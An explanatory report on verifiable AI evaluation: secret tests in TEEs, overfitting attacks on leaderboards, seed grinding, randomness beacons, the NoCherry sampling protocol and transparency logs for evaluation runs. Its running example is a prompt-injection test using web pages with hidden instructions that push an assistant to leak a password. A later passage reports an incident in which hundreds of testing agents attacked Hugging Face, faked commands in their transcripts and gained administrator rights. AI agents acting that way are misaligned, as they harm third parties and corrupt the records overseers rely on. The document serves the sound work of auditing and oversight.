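One option is for the auditor to keep a secret test and load it, encrypted, into a TEE. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) write in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators want secrecy because developers might train on the test, and because tests on subjects such as cybersecurity may contain dangerous information. Testing a model through the developer's ordinary online service doesn't provide this secrecy, because the developer can record every question. According to Bucknall and colleagues,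 this is why OpenAI's o3 was tested only on the "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI puzzle test and not on the fully held-out one.

In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the developer never sees the test and only one total leaves the TEE. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes a similar system, in which the evaluator writes the test using a mock version of the model's interface, and both sides then stream their secret files into the TEE. The auditor can use the same test for many models, which makes their scores easy to compare. But the test is harder to keep secret when the model is an agent with internet access, because any part of a question that it searches for online leaves the TEE.

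Another option is to write new questions after the developer has committed to its model. The model can't have memorised questions that did not exist during its training, although it may have seen similar ones. This suits the password-leak test, because an auditor could make 100 new web pages fairly quickly. It is less practical for difficult exams. If each question took an expert one hour, the 10,000 cases in the example above would take about five years of full-time work. The new questions might also be easier or harder than the last set, so the auditor couldn't directly compare this year's model with last year's.

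Once the developer has committed to its model, the auditor can save work by drawing the questions from a very large pool or having a program generate them. A program could generate millions of web pages with instructions worded and hidden in different ways, and public randomness could decide which pages to use. The developer could still train on other pages from the same program. That would be fine if the pages covered most of the tricks a real attacker might use, but otherwise the assistant might learn only to recognise that program's tricks.

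A developer that sees the questions after committing can't use them to improve its score in that audit, but it can use them to prepare its next model. Luck and colleagues therefore conclude that auditors need a continuing supply of fresh data, unless they can hide the questions during the audit. An auditor could hide them with a TEE or with *secure multiparty computation*, which lets two parties calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The auditor could instead check the model's answers to customers' real queries after release, as two of the nine schemes do. That avoids a separate test, but the auditor would discover a dangerous model only after people had started using it.

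### How a secret test wears out

Even a perfectly hidden test becomes less reliable with use, because every score reveals something about the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) demonstrates this with an attack on machine-learning competitions in which entrants repeatedly submit answers to the same test and see a score each time.

Suppose a secret test has 500 yes-or-no questions. A developer submits a hundred programs that contain no knowledge of the subject and answer each question by flipping a coin. The coin is a hash of the question and a secret key, different for each program, so a program always gives the same answer to the same question. The developer keeps the programs that score at least 50%. There will be about fifty, with an average score of about 51.7%. The developer then makes a final program that answers each question by majority vote among them.

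This final program scores about 60% on the secret test, and with 1,000 submissions instead of a hundred it would score about 78%. Yet it would get only about 50% on any other questions, and the developer never saw any of the test questions. The attack works because the vote combines programs that each happened to match the secret answers slightly more often than chance. Blum and Hardt show that the false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions.

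Ordinary tuning can inflate a score, because if a team keeps every change that raises it, some of those changes will have helped only by luck. This could be a problem even when nobody has leaked the test. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), which discusses how competitions should score their entrants, notes that by 2024 ARC Prize had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks. The organisers acknowledged that this created a risk of overfitting.

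### Revealing less

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the *Ladder*, shows a developer a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. In the version they recommend for real competitions, the margin depends on how much the two models' answers vary. For two coin-flip programs on the 500-question test, the margin is about 3.2 points.

Suppose the developer's first program scores 50%. Each later program has only about an 8% chance of scoring high enough to get a new result. If one of them gets 54%, the next has to score more than 57.2%, which fewer than one in a thousand will do. So the developer will probably see only two or three different scores from a hundred submissions, and a vote among so few programs gains almost nothing. The Ladder prevents the developer from building on the ordinary advantage of reporting the best of many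 runs, but it doesn't remove that advantage.

The margin is smaller when two models are similar. If one was right and the other wrong on only 10% of the questions, the margin would be about 1.4 points, so a developer could still get credit for a modest improvement. Blum and Hardt also used the Ladder to rescore a real competition with 1,785 valid submissions, and the ranking was almost the same as the organisers', so honest entrants would have lost very little. However, the Ladder works less well when a developer uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so a developer with ten accounts would require a test about ten times as long.

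*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a different remedy, the *reusable holdout*. The developer has a set of practice questions, and the auditor has a secret set of the same kind. An algorithm called Thresholdout compares the developer's scores on the two sets. If the scores are close, it returns the practice score. If they are far apart, it returns the secret score with random noise added. After doing this a fixed number of times, it stops answering.

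Suppose the threshold is 4 points and the budget is ten. A developer's model scores 80% on the practice set and 79% on the secret one, so Thresholdout returns 80%. The developer then tunes the model until it scores 90% on the practice set, but its secret score falls to 78%. Thresholdout might return 78.6%, and the budget drops to nine. The developer learns that the improvement didn't carry over to the secret set, but doesn't learn the exact secret score. Thresholdout also adds noise to the threshold, which makes it harder to work out the secret score by approaching the threshold in small steps.

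Dwork and colleagues prove that this can work for a huge number of questions to the algorithm if only a few of them involve overfitting. But the proof requires far more data than an AI evaluation would have. Their formula requires about 69 million secret test questions to keep 1,000 answers within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. The proof for the Ladder requires less data, but still more than 30,000 test questions to keep the hundredth score within 10 points. Both methods may work much better in practice than these worst-case figures suggest, but an auditor with 500 questions would be relying on experience with the methods, not on the proofs.

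### Pass or fail, and a limit on attempts

A simpler approach is to limit the number of attempts and tell the developer only whether each model passed. Dwork and colleagues show how to measure how much this helps by counting the possible replies. Suppose a developer keeps submitting models and stops at the first pass. Until then, every reply is "fail", so the developer could have listed in advance the models it would try. The secret test is therefore independent of them. If a bad model has a 0.07% chance of passing once, the chance that any of ten bad models passes is at most 0.7%, the same limit as if the auditor had written a new test for each.

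Exact scores give the developer much more information. A test with 10,000 questions has 10,001 possible scores, and the developer could prepare a different second model for each one. The same counting would multiply the 0.07% by 10,001, which leaves no guarantee for the second attempt. This is the worst case, and a real developer would usually learn far less from one score. But it suggests that an auditor should withhold exact scores while a developer still has attempts left. The auditor could publish them all after retiring the test, so that readers learn whether a model passed easily or only just.

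An auditor that limits each developer to ten attempts has to know when two submissions come from the same developer, or a developer could get around the limit by submitting under other companies' names. The limit also has to cover later models. A developer that used five attempts on last year's model has already learned something about the test, and resetting its count would give it five more attempts than the calculation allows.

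### The cost of secrecy

Outsiders can't check the quality of a test they aren't allowed to see. The questions might be trivial, the official answers might be wrong, or the scoring program might reject correct answers, and a single total score would reveal none of these faults. An attestation with the test's hash would show only that the auditor had used a particular file.

This makes mistakes harder to correct. A developer that gets an unfairly low score can't point to the faulty questions, and a critic can't show that a high score came from an easy test. If the developer pays the auditor, both may be happy with an easy one. Bucknall and colleagues add that evaluators may also want to hide their methods and metrics, since developers could otherwise build models to suit the metrics. Readers would then know little about what a model's score measured.

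An auditor can reduce these problems by publishing a few sample questions and letting independent experts read the rest in confidence. It can also commit to the test before using it and reveal the questions when it retires the test. Anyone could then look for mistakes, though perhaps a year after people had relied on the results. A test that contains instructions for making a pathogen might never be safe to publish, so its quality would depend on the few experts allowed to read it.

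## Who should choose the seeds and the sample?

Even if the developer can't see the test until it has fixed its model, somebody still has to pick the seeds and draw the questions from a larger pool. The example plan for the password-leak test left little choice of seeds, since run 1 used seed 1, run 2 used seed 2 and so on. But suppose a plan lists a single arbitrary-looking seed. The developer might have tried 1,000 seeds in private, committed to a plan that listed the best one and then made one attested run. The commitment wouldn't reveal the search, because it fixes the seed without recording how the developer found it. If the system is deterministic, the search could raise its score on the 500-question test by about 6.6 points.

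Computing the seed from the committed data doesn't stop the developer from influencing it. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024) describes an audit system, ZkAudit, that can get its random bits this way. The developer hashes its data in a tree, combining hashes until only one is left, and this last hash (the *Merkle root*) supplies the random bits. Nobody can choose a seed and work backwards to data that would produce it. But if the commitment contains anything harmless that the developer can change, such as a salt or the order of two records, the developer can keep changing it until it gets a seed it likes, then show only that version. This is called *grinding*.

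How much it matters that a developer can try many seeds depends on what the seed is for. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) proposes a way to prove which data a developer used to train a model. Its method computes the training seed from the dataset and a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, so that the developer can run several experiments. This allows about 4.3 billion possible seeds, which is far too few to find random starting weights that happen to resemble a large finished model, one of the tricks the seed is meant to prevent, but far more than enough to find a test score that is high by luck.

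### Three sources of randomness

The seed therefore has to depend on something the developer can't choose or predict when it commits. The simplest source is a nonce from the auditor. Chantasantitam and colleagues normally recommend a timestamp as the challenge value, because the person who checks an attestation takes no part in the run. But they recommend a nonce for attestations of a model's answers to users, so that the developer can't cherry-pick favourable executions. The verifier would publish nonces with expiry times. It could also require each attestation to cover the whole chat session rather than only the latest answer.

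They don't extend this advice to evaluations, and a nonce that only labels an attestation would not be enough there. If the nonce were valid for an hour, a developer could use it for seven attested runs of MMLU, at about eight minutes each, and show only the best. To prevent this, the testing program would also have to compute its seeds from the nonce, so that repeating the run gave the same result.

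The auditor must also keep its choice secret until the developer has committed. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, apply this rule to companies that fine-tune models for customers in the cloud. The company commits to hashes of intermediate training states, and the customer later picks parts of the computation for a TEE to repeat. Jin and colleagues advise customers to start checking only after the company has made all its commitments. If a customer checks during training, the company can watch when the TEE runs and may learn which parts the customer tends not to check.

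A customer who checks its own job can trust its own random choices, but outsiders who rely on an auditor's report can't tell whether the auditor drew the nonce at random or tried several and picked one that suited the developer.

A second option is for the auditor and the developer to generate the seed together. For example, each could pick a number from 0 to 999, and the last three digits of the sum would be the seed. If the auditor picks 417 and the developer picks 825, the sum is 1242 and the seed is 242. Both commit to their numbers before either reveals one, so the seed is random as long as at least one of them picked at random.

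The weakness is that whoever reveals last already knows the result. If the auditor reveals 417 first, the developer can run the test privately with seed 242. If the model fails, the developer can claim that its computer crashed and ask to start again, which gives a bad model a second chance to pass. Treating a refusal to reveal as a failed test removes this advantage.

Cryptographers have a stricter requirement called *unbiasability*. As *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) explains it, a group's joint output must stay unbiased even if an attacker controls some members' keys and can withhold their contributions at any time. The definition is for *verifiable random functions*, in which each key gives only one provable output for each input, so a member can refuse to contribute but can't swap in a more convenient contribution.

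The third option is a public randomness beacon. The US standards agency NIST runs one that releases 512 random bits every minute. Users have to trust NIST not to choose the bits or reveal them early to anyone. *Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (2025) points out that users can combine these bits with bits from other sources, and the result is random if even one source is. This fails if someone can choose the bits from one source after seeing the others, which is the last-revealer problem again.

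Another beacon, drand, splits the job among many independent operators. Any large enough group of them can produce the next value, so a few can't block it by refusing to take part. Each round has only one valid value, which anyone can check with a public key. If enough operators colluded, they could work out future values and tell a developer, but they couldn't choose them.

A blockchain can serve a similar purpose. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) takes the seed for a training job from the previous block, so anyone who trained a model in advance has to train it again with the new seed. It also suggests hashing the block together with the trainer's identity, so that nobody else can claim the training as their own.

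| Source of the seed | Who has to be honest | What a later reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of the developer's own data | The developer | That the seed matches the data, but not how many versions the developer tried |
| Auditor's nonce | The auditor | That the run used the nonce, but not how the auditor chose it |
| Joint draw | At least one contributor | That each contribution matches its commitment |
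| Public beacon | The operator, or enough of the operators | That the value is the official one for that time |

### A nonce for bank examiners

Uddin and colleagues combine the first and third options in their design for checking the fairness of lending models. The examiner takes a value from a public beacon, hashes it together with the name of the examination period, and signs the hash:

nonce = Sign(examiner's key, H(beacon value, period))

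The examiner publishes a signed nonce in a registry, and a fixed formula turns it into a list of mortgage records. The bank's zero-knowledge proof should then also show that the bank used exactly those records. The signature assures the bank that the nonce came from the examiner. A randomness beacon is meant to stop a corrupt examiner from picking a nonce that gives a friendly bank an easy sample.

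Uddin and colleagues point out that an examiner could still watch the beacon and wait for a convenient value. The NIST beacon would provide 1,440 values a day. They therefore propose publishing a timetable for all banks, for example at the start of each quarter, that fixes when the examiner will take each value.

The formula may leave another gap, because many common signature schemes let the signer produce several valid signatures for the same message. Since the nonce is the signature itself, an examiner could keep signing the same hash until one signature selected a good sample. A scheme that allows only one signature per message, like the one behind drand, would prevent this. So would using the hash as the seed and the signature only to show where the hash came from.

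Uddin and colleagues found a larger problem in their own protocol, which is that the bank could remove unflattering loans from the pool before the nonce arrives. They propose that the bank commit to the whole pool when it submits its regular regulatory filings, before the examiner issues any nonce for that period. Banks already have to submit these filings by set dates and can't quietly change them later.

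Their experiments used only a fixed, published text as the nonce and sampled from a local copy of the mortgage data, without committing to the pool first.

### NoCherry

*Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) gives the most detailed protocol for a public draw. The protocol, NoCherry, samples items from a private dataset but doesn't run a model or produce a score. In the main example, an organisation wants to convince outsiders that the questions in its secret benchmark are good without publishing them all. It could reveal a hundred questions, but outsiders would suspect it of picking the best ones.

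The idea is older than AI audits. Karamuk and colleagues mention an internet standards procedure from 2004 that fills committees by applying public random numbers, announced in advance, to a published list of candidates. Election auditors likewise fix a list of ballots before drawing a public seed to decide which to inspect. NoCherry applies this to private data and adds several independent servers to confirm when the list was fixed.

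It works as follows:

1. Commit. The data holder hashes each item, adds a separate 32-byte salt and hashes the result again. It puts all the salted hashes in a list, together with the share of items it will reveal and a name for the audit, and signs the list. The list also includes the number of the beacon's current round, which Karamuk and colleagues call the *anchor*.
2. Register. The data holder sends the signed list to several servers run by different organisations. Each server records the time of arrival on its own clock. The servers see the hashes but not the items.
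3. Draw. The sample depends on the value that drand publishes two rounds after the anchor. If the anchor is round 500, everyone uses round 502. A server that receives the list too late has to reject it and may not switch to another round.
4. Select. Each server calculates which items the value selects and returns a signed receipt with the list, the time and the selection.
5. Reveal. The data holder publishes the selected items and their salts. It may add others, but has to label them as voluntary.
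6. Verify. Anyone can check the signatures, the times, the beacon value and the hashes, and repeat the selection. A selected item that the data holder doesn't reveal counts as a failure.

The selection uses HMAC, a hash function that also takes a key. Here the key is the beacon value ρ. For each item, the server feeds in the hash of the whole signed list, h, and the item's salted hash, cᵢ. It reads the result as a whole number between 0 and 2⁶⁴ − 1. If p is the share to reveal, item i is selected when

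HMAC(ρ; h, cᵢ) < p × 2⁶⁴

With p = 0.1, each item has a 10% chance of selection, and the size of the sample varies. In the alternative *batch mode*, the beacon value and h determine a shuffle of the list, and the data holder reveals an exact number of items from it. If the data holder changes even one salt, both methods redraw the whole sample.

Drand publishes a value every three seconds. The servers leave a one-second margin for inaccurate clocks, so the data holder has two to five seconds after signing to reach every server. If the draw came only one round after the anchor, a list signed in the last second of a round would already be too late.

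### Does the timing work?

Karamuk and colleagues tested the anchor with three servers on a local network and the live drand beacon. They sent the same list to all three, with artificial delays of up to three seconds between the first and last arrival. Without an anchor, each server used the next beacon round after it received the list. The servers used different rounds in 30 of 60 trials at a delay of 1.5 seconds, and in all 60 at three seconds. Nearly all these mismatches led to different samples, so a data holder could have kept the one it preferred.

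With the anchor, the servers never disagreed. They accepted 807 of 1,890 submissions, and every accepted submission used the right round. The acceptance rate was low partly because the researchers deliberately delayed many submissions by one to six seconds. But even when submissions were sent immediately, the servers accepted only 70% of those for which the data holder had asked a public drand server for the latest round, because the answer was often out of date. When the data holder also worked out the round from its own clock and used the later of the two, the servers accepted 97%. The remaining 3% all had artificial delays of 2.5 seconds or more.

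These tests show that the rule works on a local network, but not how often servers on different continents, with less accurate clocks, would reject an honest submission. Computing time should not be an obstacle, since a laptop checked a receipt for 100,000 items in under a quarter of a second.

NoCherry also relies on assumptions that no timing test can check. Any drand operators who collude must be too few to learn the values early, and at least one of the required servers must report the time correctly. A dishonest server could accept a list after the draw and record an earlier time, and nobody could tell from its receipt. The reader of an audit therefore decides beforehand which servers' receipts to require, so that the data holder would have to corrupt all of them to backdate a list.

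Other beacons could replace drand if they met the same conditions. Karamuk and colleagues rule out RANDAO, the random value produced by the Ethereum blockchain, because the participants who contribute last in each period can bias it.

### What a random sample catches

Suppose the dataset contains k bad items, such as questions with wrong official answers, and each item has a chance p of selection. The sample misses a particular bad item with probability 1 − p and misses all of them with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

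1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

| Share of items revealed | 1 bad item | 5 bad items | 10 bad items | 50 bad items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 5% | 5% | 23% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% | 99% |

If a dataset contains ten bad items, revealing a random 10% of it exposes at least one of them about 65% of the time, whether the dataset has 1,000 items or 100,000. A random sample will probably expose widespread faults but is likely to miss a few isolated ones. These figures assume that reviewers recognise a bad item when they see it.

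Batch mode gives almost the same results as the other method when bad items are rare, but the two can differ on small datasets. If half of 100 items are bad and the data holder reveals 1%, batch mode selects exactly one item and has a 50% chance of catching a bad one. The other method has a 39.5% chance, mainly because it selects no items about 37% of the time.

Jin and colleagues use the batch formula for their checks on cloud training. If a company tampers with 100 of 1,000 parts of the computation and the customer checks ten, the customer has about a 65% chance of detecting the tampering. They argue that being caught once would destroy trust in the company, so even a modest chance of detection may deter cheating.

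Karamuk and colleagues consider a dishonest data holder that gains G by hiding one bad item and loses R if somebody finds it. They calculate that, with a 10% chance of detection, honesty is the better choice only when R is at least nine times G. This assumes that the data holder cares only about its average gain and gets only one draw.

### Grinding the sample

Even with a random beacon and genuine receipts, the data holder could get more draws by registering the same data several times. It could prepare five lists that differ only in their salts, register all five before the same beacon round, and then show only the receipt whose sample looks best.

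Suppose 10 of 1,000 items are bad and the data holder has to reveal exactly 100. A single draw catches at least one bad item with probability 0.653, so the data holder escapes with probability of about 0.35. With five hidden draws, it gets caught only if all five samples contain a bad item:

1 − 0.653⁵ = 0.88

Five draws therefore raise the data holder's chance of escaping from 35% to 88%. With 50 bad items, five draws raise it only from 0.45% to 2.2%, but the data holder can keep drawing. It would need about 220 draws on average to find a sample that misses all 50, and preparing a list of 1,000 hashes takes almost no computing time.

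Grinding also weakens the deterrent. If a single bad item has a 10% chance of appearing in each sample, the chance that it appears in all five is only 1 in 100,000. By the earlier calculation, the penalty would have to be 99,999 times the gain.

NoCherry addresses this with the *name rule*. Before the audit, the reader and the data holder agree on the required servers and on a name, which consists of the data holder's signing key, the name of a series and a number within it. Each server may register only one list under that name. If at least one required server follows the rule, only one list can collect all the receipts. Registering one version with some servers and a second version with the others would leave both without a full set of receipts.

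The data holder might also abandon a draw. Once the beacon value is public, it can calculate the sample before anyone else has seen a receipt. If the sample contains a bad item, it could claim that a server never responded and ask to try again under a new name. Karamuk and colleagues therefore tell the reader to ask the servers directly what they registered under the old name. If any of them has a list signed by the data holder, the audit must use that list, and fails unless the data holder can produce all the receipts and reveal the sample. The reader may accept a new name only if every required server replies and none has a list under the old one.

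This means an honest data holder can fail through no fault of its own. If two servers register its list and the third is offline, the data holder lacks a complete set of receipts and isn't allowed a second draw. Requiring more servers makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but it also increases the chance of a broken server. If each server independently failed 1% of the time, an audit that required five would fail about 5% of honest data holders. Karamuk and colleagues suggest using a later beacon round, which would help with slow connections but not with a server that is down all day.

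The rule also depends on who can choose names. Anyone can create new signing keys, so the rule doesn't protect a reader who accepts any key or name. Karamuk and colleagues plan a deployment in which institutions join a shared video benchmark by invitation and each has only one identity. They leave a public log of all registrations to future work.

### Adapting the draw to an evaluation run

Karamuk and colleagues don't apply NoCherry to the seeds of an evaluation, but its steps could be adapted for that purpose. Suppose an auditor has a pool of 10,000 web pages with hidden instructions and wants to test the password assistant on 100 of them:

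1. The auditor commits to the pool. The developer commits to an evaluation plan that fixes the model, the prompts, the scaffold and the number of runs.
2. Both register their commitments with the same servers, under names agreed in advance, and use the same anchor.
3. Two rounds later, drand publishes the value that decides the draw.
4. The testing program inside the TEE checks the receipts and the beacon's signature. It uses the beacon value and the hash of the pool to shuffle the pages and takes the first 100, which also fixes their order.
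5. It calculates the seed for each run by hashing the beacon value, the hash of the plan and the number of the run.
6. The TEE makes the runs and signs an attestation that includes the receipts, the beacon value and the results. A reader can then recalculate every seed and check that the program used the right pages.

Neither side can choose a favourable draw, because both commit before the beacon value exists. The pages selected don't depend on the developer's plan, so if several companies commit before the same beacon round, the auditor can give them all the same pages, which makes their scores easier to compare.

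The developer would still see the beacon value before making the attested run. If it obtained the pages, it could run the test with the official seeds on an ordinary machine, then claim a crash if the result was bad. The check against abandoned draws is therefore needed here too, along with the rule that reporting no result by the deadline counts as a failure.

Fixed seeds also don't guarantee identical runs. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), which is about repeating a training run on different hardware, requires the trainer and the auditor to share both a seed and a random number generator. Given the same seed, one PyTorch function produced identical random numbers on five types of GPU only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. The researchers got around this by joining shorter lists. An evaluation plan should therefore name the generator as well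 as the rule for choosing seeds.

Even then, rounding differences can change what an agent does, as happened with Qwen3-32B at temperature 0. A developer could therefore repeat the attested run with the same official seeds and keep the best result. Integer arithmetic, which Solberg uses, would remove this source of variation. Without it, readers would still need to know how many attested runs the developer had made.

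### The wrong pool

A random sample represents only the pool it comes from. Karamuk and colleagues acknowledge that NoCherry can show the quality of the items on the list, but not that the data holder left nothing off it. A benchmark's owner could delete 200 faulty questions, commit to the other 800, and then describe a sample of those as representative of all 1,000. The signatures and beacon values would not reveal the deletion. Election audits have the same limitation, so officials check separately that the list of ballots is complete.

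The data holder could also list an invented hash for an item that doesn't exist yet. This would be riskier, because the holder couldn't produce a matching item if the beacon selected that entry.

Uddin and colleagues' solution works better for banks than it would for most AI tests, because an examiner can compare the pool with the bank's official filings. The password-leak test has no official record of all the ways an attacker might hide an instruction, so someone who knows how real attacks work has to judge whether the pool covers them.

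## How can outsiders check that every attested run was logged?

Readers can't rely on a developer's own files to learn how many attested runs it made, because the developer could have deleted the records of bad runs. Someone else has to keep the list, and a transparency log lets readers check that the keeper hasn't altered it. Web browsers already rely on such logs, so the technology is well tested, but the browsers' logs don't provide everything that evaluations need.

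### How a transparency log works

When someone visits their bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, which is a signed statement from a certification authority that a public key belongs to the bank. An authority might mistakenly sign a certificate that lists a thief's key as the bank's, and the bank might never find out. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) describes public logs that help catch such certificates. Anyone can submit a certificate to a log and get back a signed timestamp. The bank watches the logs for certificates it didn't order. Browsers are eventually meant to refuse any certificate that isn't in a log, which gives authorities a strong reason to log everything they issue.

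The log hashes its entries into a Merkle tree. Suppose it has eight entries, whose hashes are h1 to h8:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Entries | h1, h2, h3, h4, h5, h6, h7, h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8) |
| Fours | h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78) |
| Root | H(h1234, h5678) |

The log's operator signs the root together with the date and the number of entries. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the operator sends the reader an *inclusion proof*, which consists of the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The reader hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines that with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. The proof grows slowly as the log gets longer, so a proof for a log with a million entries needs only 20 hashes.

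The log puts a 0 byte in front of an entry before hashing it, and a 1 byte in front of a pair of hashes before hashing the pair. Without these bytes, someone could pass off h3 followed by h4, which hashes to h34, as a log entry, even though nobody submitted it.

A *consistency proof* shows that the log has only grown. Suppose a reader saved the root yesterday, when the log had six entries and the root was H(h1234, h56). Today the log sends h1234, h56 and h78. The reader checks that the first two hashes give yesterday's root and that all three give today's. If the operator had deleted or edited any of the first six entries overnight, at least one check would fail.

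Neither proof stops an operator from keeping two logs. The operator could show a regulator a log that contains a failed run and show customers one that omits it, and both would pass every check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, conclude that users have to trust each log's operator, and leave the remedies to other work.

One remedy is to have independent *witnesses* sign the root as well. Each witness keeps a copy of the last root it signed and requires a consistency proof before signing a new one, so an honest witness will never sign two conflicting logs. Suppose there are five witnesses and readers require four signatures. Any two groups of four share at least three members, so the operator could get two conflicting logs signed only if at least three witnesses cheated. If readers accepted a single signature, the operator could show one log to one witness and the other log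 to another.

### Logs for any kind of statement

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has extended this idea beyond certificates. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) defines a log for signed statements of any kind. The architecture, called SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust), was designed for software, where a statement might list a program's components or report security test results. The log could also hold evaluation results.

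Each statement must name its issuer and its subject, so a reader can ask for everything a company has registered about a product. The log has a *registration policy*, which sets the conditions for accepting a statement. The operator must put the policy in the log and keep enough information for an auditor to repeat the checks later. A policy for evaluations might accept only statements signed inside a TEE that runs an approved testing program.

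The log returns a receipt containing an inclusion proof, which readers can check without contacting the log. If a statement is too large or too sensitive to send, the issuer can register its hash. The companion document that defines the software interface was still with the standards editor in August 2026, according to the IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page.

### Why a log of results can be incomplete

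Birkholz and colleagues warn that issuers can register some of their statements and withhold others. They advise rejecting any statement that comes without a receipt from a trusted log. This works well for certificates, because a thief has to show a false certificate to a browser to gain anything from it. But a developer never has to show anyone a bad evaluation run, so even if readers rejected all unlogged results, the developer could still log the good runs and leave out the bad ones.

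Some tools make selective reporting very easy. insidellms' *Verifiable Evaluation* describes a program that attests and signs evaluation runs and can get SCITT receipts for them. Its first step requires the folder of a completed run, so a developer with ten such folders could pick the best one and get a genuine signature and receipt for it.

The protocol of Schnabl and colleagues is better, because the TEE sends the result to the log without needing the developer's approval. The TEE also creates new keys for every audit, so the developer can't reuse the auditor's last upload, which only the previous TEE could open. The auditor has to upload the test again for each run, and can therefore count the runs. But outsiders would have to trust the auditor's count, and if the developer supplied the test, there would be no independent count.

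The machine's owner can still keep a bad result out of the log by cutting the power during a run or blocking the final signed attestation. In the pseudocode, the TEE publishes the score before that attestation. The prototype's enclaves have no network connection of their own, so everything they send passes through the host machine. The owner could read a bad score, block the attestation, blame the network and start again. The log would then contain at most the TEE's opening attestation, which identifies neither the model nor the test.

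### Rebuilding a record afterwards

A 2026 investigation illustrates how difficult it is to find out later what happened in a set of runs. In July, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software, when about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reported on the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and worked from the files OpenAI gave them.

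METR began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the message board the agents used to coordinate. Together, the two overlapping sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. To look for gaps, METR took 100 random messages from a copy of the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that these transcripts contained only a bit over 90% of that activity, because most had small pieces missing and some ended early.

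METR could make this check only because the agents had left a second record, the message board. If a developer deletes an ordinary evaluation run, there may be no other record of it.

On other points, METR had to rely on what OpenAI told it. OpenAI "attested" that the transcripts were unredacted, meaning that it said so without a hardware signature. METR noticed no evidence of redaction. OpenAI also estimated that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through the same software. METR thought the estimate was consistent with what it had seen but didn't investigate it carefully. It praised OpenAI for sharing so much.

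The agents' behaviour was another reason for doubt. They had faked some of the commands shown in over 7% of the transcripts, though METR found only small and obvious tests of the technique. According to OpenAI, they had also gained administrator rights by 19 July on a cluster running the software that hosted the board, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the board's contents in any important way, but couldn't rule it out.

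If OpenAI had registered each run in an outside log when it started, METR could have compared that list with the files it received. The list would not have exposed the faked commands, since a falsified transcript can be hashed and logged like any other. Exposing them would have required a program outside the agents' control to record each command as it ran.

### Opening and closing entries

A developer can hide a bad run if runs are logged only when their results are ready. Each run should therefore be logged before anyone can know how it will turn out. Similarly, in Certificate Transparency, an authority can log a *precertificate* to announce a certificate it is about to issue. Laurie and colleagues treat this as a binding intention to issue the certificate. Anyone who sees the precertificate may presume that the certificate exists, and the authority is accountable for it even if it never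 issues the certificate.

An evaluation log could treat the start of a run the same way. The following design combines this idea with attestations, commitments and SCITT-style receipts:

1. Plan. The developer registers its evaluation plan, which names the log, the number of runs and the number of restarts allowed after crashes.
2. Load. The TEE starts up and creates new keys. The developer uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test. The TEE decrypts and hashes the model but leaves the test encrypted.
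3. Open. The TEE signs an *opening entry* and sends it to the log. The entry contains the hashes of the plan and the model, the auditor's name for the test, the number of the run and a fresh random value.
4. Receipt. The log adds the entry and returns a signed receipt, which the TEE checks.
5. Run. The TEE decrypts the test and runs it on the model.
6. Seal. The TEE encrypts the result so that nobody can read it yet.
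7. Close. The TEE sends the sealed result to the log in a *closing entry* that refers to the opening one. The log accepts only one closing entry for each opening, and none after the deadline.
8. Reveal. Once the deadline has passed, the results are unsealed and readers match the openings with the closings.

The receipt in step 4 has to prove that the entry is already in the log. A Certificate Transparency timestamp wouldn't be enough, because it is only the log's promise to add the entry within a fixed time. SCITT requires the log to register a statement before releasing its receipt.

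If an opening entry has no closing entry by the deadline, readers count that run as a failure. The developer can still cut the power or block a message, but the opening entry remains in the log and shows the run's model and test. The deadline must use the log's clock, since the machine's owner may be able to change the time supplied to the TEE.

Suppose the company with the password assistant plans ten runs and allows one restart. If the log has twelve openings and ten closings, two runs never finished. The allowed restart accounts for one of them. The other is counted as if the assistant leaked the password in all 100 trials, which puts the company over its limit of 40.

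This rule will sometimes punish honest companies. If each run has a 1% chance of crashing, about one honest company in 200 will have more than one crash before it completes ten runs. If the chance is 5%, which is plausible for long tests of agents, about one in ten will. Allowing three restarts would reduce that to about one in 300.

More restarts would normally help cheats as well, because a company could blame a bad score on a crash and try again. Sealing the result prevents this, because a company that can't see the score doesn't know which runs to crash. Stopping a run then replaces one random result with another, and the chance of passing stays the same, so auditors can be fairly generous about crashes.

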